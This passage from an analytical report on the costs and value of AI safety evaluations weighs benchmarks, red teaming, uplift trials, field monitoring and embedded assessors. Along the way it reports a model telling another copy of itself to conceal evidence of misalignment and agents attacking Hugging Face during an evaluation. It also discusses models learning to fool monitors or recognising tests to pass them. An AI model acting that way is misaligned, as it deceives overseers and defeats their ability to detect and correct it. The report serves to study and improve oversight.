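Rerunning a transcript doesn't show how people would have behaved. If a developer tightens a filter and the number of dangerous requests falls, people may have given up, moved to another company's model or learned to disguise what they want. The developer could find out by applying the change to a random half of accounts. That is acceptable for minor harms, but few developers would leave half their users with a weaker filter against biological weapons.

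### When fewer incidents would be worse news

METR found OpenAI's internal incidents useful in judging GPT-5.6 Sol when its own time-horizon result for the model was too uncertain to rely on. The incidents included Sol telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found their discovery reassuring because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these fairly open forms of misbehaviour, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR gave OpenAI credit for monitoring internal use extensively, sharing what it found, and avoiding training the model to have harmless-looking reasoning, which might teach it to hide its intentions.

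On the same reasoning, METR said that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in incidents after a developer removes a training task that rewarded cheating is consistent with a safer model, but after a developer trains the model on its monitor's verdicts, a fall could also mean that the model has learned to fool the monitor. Outsiders need to know about the training to tell these apart, and METR now proposes analysing developers' internal incidents together with whether training may be suppressing signs of something worse.

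METR published its assessment on 26 June 2026, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face began 15 days later. About 5% of the agents were running on Sol, and the rest on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. METR's argument concerned the monitoring of internal use, and the attack came out of an evaluation, so it doesn't refute the argument. But it does show how narrowly such reassurance applies, since a developer can have good monitoring of the agents that write its code and much weaker monitoring of the ones it is testing.

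A developer could test its monitoring directly by planting known misbehaviour in its records and counting how much of it the monitors find. This positive control would give an estimate of s for the formula above, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour it planted.

### Harms that monitoring sees too late

Field monitoring can find some harms too late. A live classifier may stop a dangerous request, but an offline monitor that finds a completed attack can only help prevent the next one. A delay of 72 days did little harm when the problem was a false tip in a spam folder, but even one day could be too long for instructions that helped somebody make a pathogen, and the harm might not become visible until long after the conversation. The evidence that justifies releasing a model with such abilities has to come from tests before release.

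Misuse of a private copy of an open-weight or stolen model becomes known only if a victim, the police or a journalist discovers it. A lack of reported incidents is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one with the same abilities, and careful attackers have good reason to choose the open one.

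## Dividing a budget among the five kinds

The table collects the earlier figures for all five kinds of evaluation. Entries marked "est." depend on assumed wages, prices or error rates.

| Kind | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Turnaround | Useful life | Question it answers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural benchmark | $0.4 million to $2.9 million | Under $1 to $9,500 a run; up to $58,500 with large token budgets (est.) | One day to two weeks | 3 and 14 months in two cases | Can the model do these tasks, and how does it act on these prompts? | Rare failures and untested situations |
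| Red teaming | Unpublished for automated attackers | $700 to $170,000 a search (est.) | Hours to two months | Under a year for saved attacks, longer for classes of attack | Can a determined searcher make the model fail? | Failures beyond the searcher's skill |
| Interpretability audit | $180 to $2,900 per tool for open models (est.); unpublished for frontier models | $8,000 to $60,000 (est.) | One to three weeks (est.) | Not measured | Does the model have properties its outputs don't show? | Properties the tools can't express |
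| Human uplift study | $1.9 million for a whole trial | Low during the trial; new participants afterwards | Over a year | Months for a model's results, longer for the no-AI baseline | Does the model help people do more? | Small effects, trained experts, later models |
| Field monitoring | Unpublished | $3 million a year to review alerts from a million daily conversations (est.) | Seconds to seven months | Current while it runs | What does the model do in real use? | Private copies, and harms found too late |

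Companies haven't published the full price of an interpretability audit or a monitoring system, so anyone dividing a budget among the five kinds has to guess what those two cost.

### Cost per year of use

An evaluation with a high initial price can still be cheap per year if it lasts a long time:

annual cost = fixed cost / useful life in years + marginal cost × models tested per year

The next table assumes 12 models a year and $1,000 for each benchmark run.

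| Evaluation | Price of the first result | Assumed life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability audit | $8,000 to $60,000 | One model | $0.1 million to $0.7 million |
| Red-team campaign of 1,700 hours | $170,000 | One model | $2.0 million |
| Virology test, to rule out danger | $0.4 million | 3 months | $1.6 million |
| Virology test, to compare models | $0.4 million | 18 months | $0.3 million |
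| Uplift trial | $1.9 million | One year | $1.9 million |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | 6 months | $5.8 million |

The trial costs 11 times as much as one red-team campaign, but a year of campaigns costs slightly more than the trial because people have to repeat the search for each model. This comparison makes the trial look better than it is, because the trial covers only the models its participants use. Per year, the trial costs a third as much as a benchmark of LAB-Bench's size that needs replacing every six months.

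The virology test appears twice because its useful life depends on what the evaluator wants to know. METR notes that much of the value of biology benchmarks was in showing that models couldn't yet beat experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, which ended that use almost immediately. Evaluators can still use the test to compare one model with the next. The trial costs 4.75 times as much as the virology test, so it is cheaper per year only if its results last more than 4.75 times as long.

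Ranking every evaluation by bits of evidence per dollar per week would mislead a funder, because the bits bear on different questions. Kaur's illustrative red-team search gives 3.2 bits when it finds nothing, and would cost $700 if it took an expert seven hours. Active Site's laboratory trial gave 3.7 bits against a 15-point rise in novices' success, and cost $1.9 million. The search provides more than 2,000 times as many bits per dollar, and dividing by the weeks each study took would widen the gap, so a funder who relied on this ranking would never pay for a trial. But the search tests whether somebody can get past a model's safeguards, and even a thousand such searches would not show whether a novice could do anything with the answers.

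Bits per dollar is a reasonable way to compare two methods of searching for the same jailbreaks. When evaluations answer different questions, a funder has to compare them by the losses each result could help prevent, minus the evaluation's price and the losses caused by waiting for the result.

### Where the next dollar should go

The usual economic rule is to spend the next dollar where it adds the most expected value, and to stop when no remaining option is worth its price. If another red-team campaign would prevent $300,000 in losses and spending the same money on monitoring would prevent $200,000, the campaign comes first. After a few campaigns have found the common failures, another one is worth less, and the money should go to monitoring.

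This rule can fail when an evaluation has a large fixed cost. Suppose a funder has $2 million. A red-team campaign costs $100,000. The first avoids $1 million in expected losses, and each later one avoids half as much as the one before. A trial costs $1.9 million and avoids $4 million in expected losses. If the funder spends $100,000 at a time, it will buy four campaigns for a net gain of about $1.5 million and can then no longer afford the trial. One campaign plus the trial would have netted $3 million. A funder therefore has to compare combinations of evaluations before it starts spending.

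Costs in dollars also don't show the shortage of staff. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, yet it considers talent a bigger obstacle than cost to running more trials. In one three-week exercise, one METR employee attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Active Site's trial occupied four people for over a year, enough staff time for about 70 one-person exercises of that length. Running a laboratory and attacking a monitoring system require different skills, so the two projects don't compete directly, but each should be judged against the best other use of its staff as well as by its price.

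METR may already be making such a choice. It lists nine reports on individual models from 2025 and only two from 2026, when it also published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two studies of companies' monitoring systems. AI has not yet relieved the shortage of evaluation designers. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Evidence that doesn't add up

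Evaluations that share a blind spot provide fewer bits of evidence together than the sum of what each provides alone. In Kaur's extreme case, a model works out that it is being tested and then follows a single policy for the rest of the evaluation. Every result depends on that policy, so the evaluator can learn no more from all the results than from knowing the policy.

Suppose a dangerous model has a probability h of recognising a whole set of tests and passing all of them. An acceptable model can at best pass with certainty, so

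likelihood ratio of a clean set of results ≥ h

If h is one half, ten tests that would each give 3.2 bits on their own give at most one bit together. In the earlier release example, the developer needed a likelihood ratio of 0.36 or less to release the model, so if h were above 0.36, no number of these tests could justify the release.

Even weak evidence can then be valuable if it doesn't depend on how the model chooses to behave. With h at one half, an audit of the model's activations would have to catch at least 28% of the dangerous models that hid, without false alarms, to bring the ratio down to 0.36. Natural language autoencoders found a planted motive 12% to 15% of the time without training data, which would not be enough. But raising that rate from 15% to 28% would help this developer more than any number of additional behavioural tests.

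### When to follow up a first result

Developers often save expensive evaluations for models that fail a cheap one. Whether this makes sense depends on the cost of a mistake after each result. The developer in the release example would lose $500 million from a dangerous release or $20 million from a needless delay. Suppose it has run the 80/10 test at a 10% prior and can now buy a perfect follow-up for $2 million.

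After an alarm, the probability of danger is 47%, so the developer would delay the model, with an expected loss of 53% × $20 million, or $10.6 million. After an all-clear, the probability of danger is 2.4%, so the developer would release the model, with an expected loss of 2.4% × $500 million, or about $12 million. A perfect follow-up would remove either loss, so it is worth more after an all-clear.

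| When the developer buys the follow-up | Average loss avoided | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only after an alarm | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Only after an all-clear | $10.0 million | $8.3 million |
| After either result | $11.8 million | $9.8 million |

The averages are weighted by how often each result occurs, and 83% of models get an all-clear. A developer that followed up only on alarms would miss most of the possible gain. If it planned to buy the follow-up regardless of the first result, it could skip the first test and save the money.

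Following up only on alarms makes more sense when misses cost less. If a dangerous release cost $100 million instead of $500 million, the follow-up would be worth $2.4 million after an all-clear and still $10.6 million after an alarm. A $5 million follow-up would then be worth buying only after an alarm.

The cost of waiting also changes the answer. Suppose the $20 million delay lasts 20 weeks and costs $1 million a week, and the developer holds the model back during the follow-up. Waiting costs money only if the model is acceptable, which is 98% likely after an all-clear but only 53% likely after an alarm. For an eight-week follow-up, the expected cost of waiting is therefore $7.8 million after an all-clear and $4.2 million after an alarm. Subtracting this cost and the follow-up's $2 million price leaves a net gain of $2.2 million after an all-clear and $4.4 million after an alarm.

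Under these assumptions, following up an all-clear is worthwhile only if it takes no more than about 10 weeks. The limit for an alarm is about 16 weeks. The developer should therefore follow up either result with a quick red-team exercise, but run a three-month study only after an alarm. A year-long trial, however accurate, is too slow for a model that the developer is holding back.

### Preparing for the next level of danger

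Evaluators also have to decide how much to spend on dangers that models don't yet pose. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this choice by placing every model on a single scale of danger. Each test looks for one level, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The model makes several assumptions:

- Evaluators can put their tests in order of severity and judge how sensitive they are at each level.
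- A test for a level the AI system hasn't reached always fails, so there are no false alarms.
- A given amount of work buys about the same sensitivity at any level.

If the system's true level is y and the tests have sensitivity r(u) at level u, then

probability that the estimate is x or lower = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from x to y

The integral is the total sensitivity between the estimate and the truth. If sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate is about 1/k levels too low on average.

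In the paper's simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is at 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, the tests have an 8% chance of failing to detect that a system has crossed the threshold by the time it reaches level 10. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%. If sensitivity is 2 up to level 6 and then drops to 0.1, the chance is only about 10%.

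Suppose an evaluator has no tests below the threshold and a fixed budget that buys five units of sensitivity above it.

| How the evaluator spends the five units | Chance of missing the crossing at level 6 | Chance of missing it at level 10 | Average underestimate at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between levels 5 and 6 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.2 levels |
| Evenly between levels 5 and 10 | 37% | 0.7% | 1.0 level |
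| Half between 5 and 6, half between 6 and 10 | 8% | 0.7% | 1.5 levels |

Concentrating tests on the threshold gives the earliest warning but doesn't show how far systems go beyond it. Dividing tests evenly tracks systems well but is slow to detect when they cross the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the frontier, they choose their next tests using estimates that are already too low, so the errors build up. If they test only for a distant threshold, they don't see systems approaching it and have less time to prepare.

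METR's old software tasks show the danger of testing only near the frontier, since leading models outgrew them within months.

Bova and colleagues also simulate a market in which competition reduces spending on new tests. Generous early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, which can make people think they understand the dangers well. Then systems outgrow the early tests and the error suddenly increases. Starting late is also expensive, because evaluators have to build more tests in less time and know less about how fast danger is rising.

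The advice to divide the money is more reliable than any exact split, because nobody knows the real sensitivities. Bova and colleagues concluded that results from METR's and Apollo Research's evaluations would be difficult to map onto the model. A single scale also leaves out changes in safeguards. An evaluator who tracked only ability would have missed that refusals had nearly disappeared in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

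### Benchmarks for every model, trials twice a year

For biological risk, METR proposes checking every new model with benchmarks and running uplift trials about twice a year to find out what the scores mean. At Active Site's price, two trials would cost $3.8 million a year. METR suggests that AI companies could pool the money or government institutes could run the trials. It adds that a trial could keep recruiting people as new models appeared if decision-makers needed constant evidence.

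The plan depends on being able to correct a release later. In the release example, the chance of danger after an all-clear is 2.4%. If the $500 million loss would build up evenly over a year, and a perfect trial after six months would let the developer stop the harm, releasing the model has an expected loss of about $6 million, compared with $19.5 million for delaying it. Release is the better choice until the possible yearly loss exceeds about $1.6 billion. If the developer publishes the weights and can't withdraw the model, that threshold falls to $810 million.

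Real trials can miss a danger, and Active Site's had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. With that chance of detecting the danger after six months, the limit would be about $990 million, not much higher than with no trial. A trial large enough to detect a doubling in the success rate would need about 500 people. At Active Site's price per participant, it would cost $6.2 million, though this estimate is probably too high because most of the costs are fixed. Organisers could instead combine four trials of the original size, but this would take two years and average results across models that might have little in common.

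The proposal is strongest for hosted models whose possible harm is serious but limited, and when trials are large enough to find the effects that matter. It is much weaker for open-weight models. It could also apply outside biology. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar schedule for auditing whole companies, with periodic deep assessments of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of what changes fastest. Matching the frequency of each assessment to how fast its subject changes is a better rule than running every assessment before every release.

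### Assessors inside the developer

Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside an AI company, with access to its systems and staff. They can use any of the five kinds of evaluation, and can start before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to start early. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that an outsider with only a chat interface can't check those procedures.

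In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six-member team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Four organisations have agreed to narrower projects at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended).

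The labour isn't expensive compared with other evaluations. If Apollo's six people worked full-time at $100 an hour, their time would cost about $420,000, less than a quarter of the price of Active Site's trial. Shorter visits can be useful too. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At the same rate, their time would have cost $24,000. The computing could cost far more, judging by the $400,000 bill for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

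Redaction limits what the public gets from this access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

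Outsiders therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of the missing evidence, which is better than trusting Anthropic alone. The evidence was also hard to interpret, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about much of it, so deeper access can improve the evidence without producing a clear answer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the projects fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo's access has a defined scope, though OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A narrow project may be a sensible way to start, but it can't support a general claim that outsiders have checked the company.

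Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedding may not achieve much if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Finding a problem during training helps with decisions only if someone can pause the training in response. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A repeatable test can also be used after the assessors leave, which makes their time better value.

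### Other evidence for rare harms

Kaur mainly proposes that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms so rare that no feasible benchmark could give useful evidence of safety, and rely on other evidence instead. Other evidence can cost far less. If a dangerous model fails once in 10,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, cutting the odds of danger a hundredfold takes 92,097 independent prompts. At an assumed $10 to write and check each one, that would cost about $920,000. Three independent red-team campaigns would be enough if each succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. At seven hours each, they would cost $2,100 in total.

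Those success rates are invented, though, and measuring the real ones on positive controls and acceptable models could cost far more than the campaigns. Kaur hasn't calculated how much evidence interpretability findings, uplift trials or expert judgment can provide. A funder can reasonably reject a benchmark for being too weak, but shouldn't assume that an alternative is stronger when its strength hasn't been measured.

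Another option for some rare harms is a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers, which makes the recorded event more common. If this raised the dangerous model's rate from 0.01% to 1%, with the acceptable model still failing half as often, the evaluator would need 458 clean results instead of 46,049 to cut the odds that the model is the dangerous one tenfold. The result would concern borderline answers, so the evaluator would also need evidence that they predict the harm itself. Field records could help. Kaur considers collecting real attackers' prompts a higher priority than enlarging existing benchmarks, and developers already have many such prompts in their logs.

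### Sharing results instead of buying them twice

Hugging Face describes how a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist might each pay to test the same model on the same benchmark. If each ran the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 programme, they would spend $160,000 in total. The EvalEval Coalition wants evaluators to share the detailed results of tests they have already run. Its project Every Eval Ever provides a common format for those results, along with software that converts records from popular testing tools into that format.

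This purpose requires the full record, including the prompts, the software around the model and the sequence of actions, as well as the final score. With that record, another researcher could check for cheating or rescore the answers without running the model again. On agent benchmarks, using a result twice halves the cost per user, while compression cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The coalition's claim that using each expensive result even twice would save more than every compression method combined is therefore too strong for these benchmarks. But evaluators can do both, and sharing also works for benchmarks in which agents train models, which have no general compression method.

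Safety evaluators can share less than this suggests, because publishing the tasks may let later models train on them, and some results describe working attacks or unreleased models. Controlled access for approved evaluators would reduce both problems, though it would need funding. Reuse also spreads mistakes. If four groups use the same faulty run, their agreement is no evidence that the result is correct, so some of the money saved should go to repeating a sample of the tests.

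Sharing records saves only the cost of running a benchmark. Building one can cost far more, so sharing task sets and human comparison scores could save more. If ten evaluators split the cost of building a benchmark of LAB-Bench's size, each would pay $290,000 instead of $2.9 million.

### Who pays and who chooses

Testing costs too much for many people who might check a developer's claims, and Hugging Face warns that this leaves control of the leaderboard to whoever can pay for the evaluation. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs of each, would cost about $171,000.

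Philanthropy pays for some of the best-known independent work. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and $600,000 for computing in July. The computing grant would pay for 15 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's programme. Donors can fund work that no developer would buy, but relying on them gives a few large donors a great deal of influence over which questions researchers study.

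Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or 80 times what METR wanted for one of its main lines of work. Accenture's team will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

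Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one customer, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in those businesses trusting the models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

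Whoever decides what to test can influence the result as much as the funder can. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says outside teams apply their own methods in open-ended tests of a particular ability. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated assessments of areas including long-running autonomy, deception and cyberattacks. An evaluator who chooses the method but not the area can still miss the most important risk. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be free to set their own criteria and change the scope when they find something unexpected.

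By controlling access, developers also affect which models outsiders study. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of which were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the latest of these was in June 2025. METR ran those tests after release, too late to influence the decision to publish the weights. Sending more assessors to the companies that invite them could make this imbalance worse, because it leaves fewer skilled people to study the models whose developers cooperate least.

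Developers could contribute to a pooled fund according to their size, and people who don't work for them would decide which evaluations to buy and would publish their reasons. Active Site's trial, which had some industry funding but no industry control, came close to this arrangement. The people choosing the evaluations could count losses to the public that a developer would leave out. They still couldn't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so a government that wanted the fund to cover every leading company would have to require developers to provide access as well as money.
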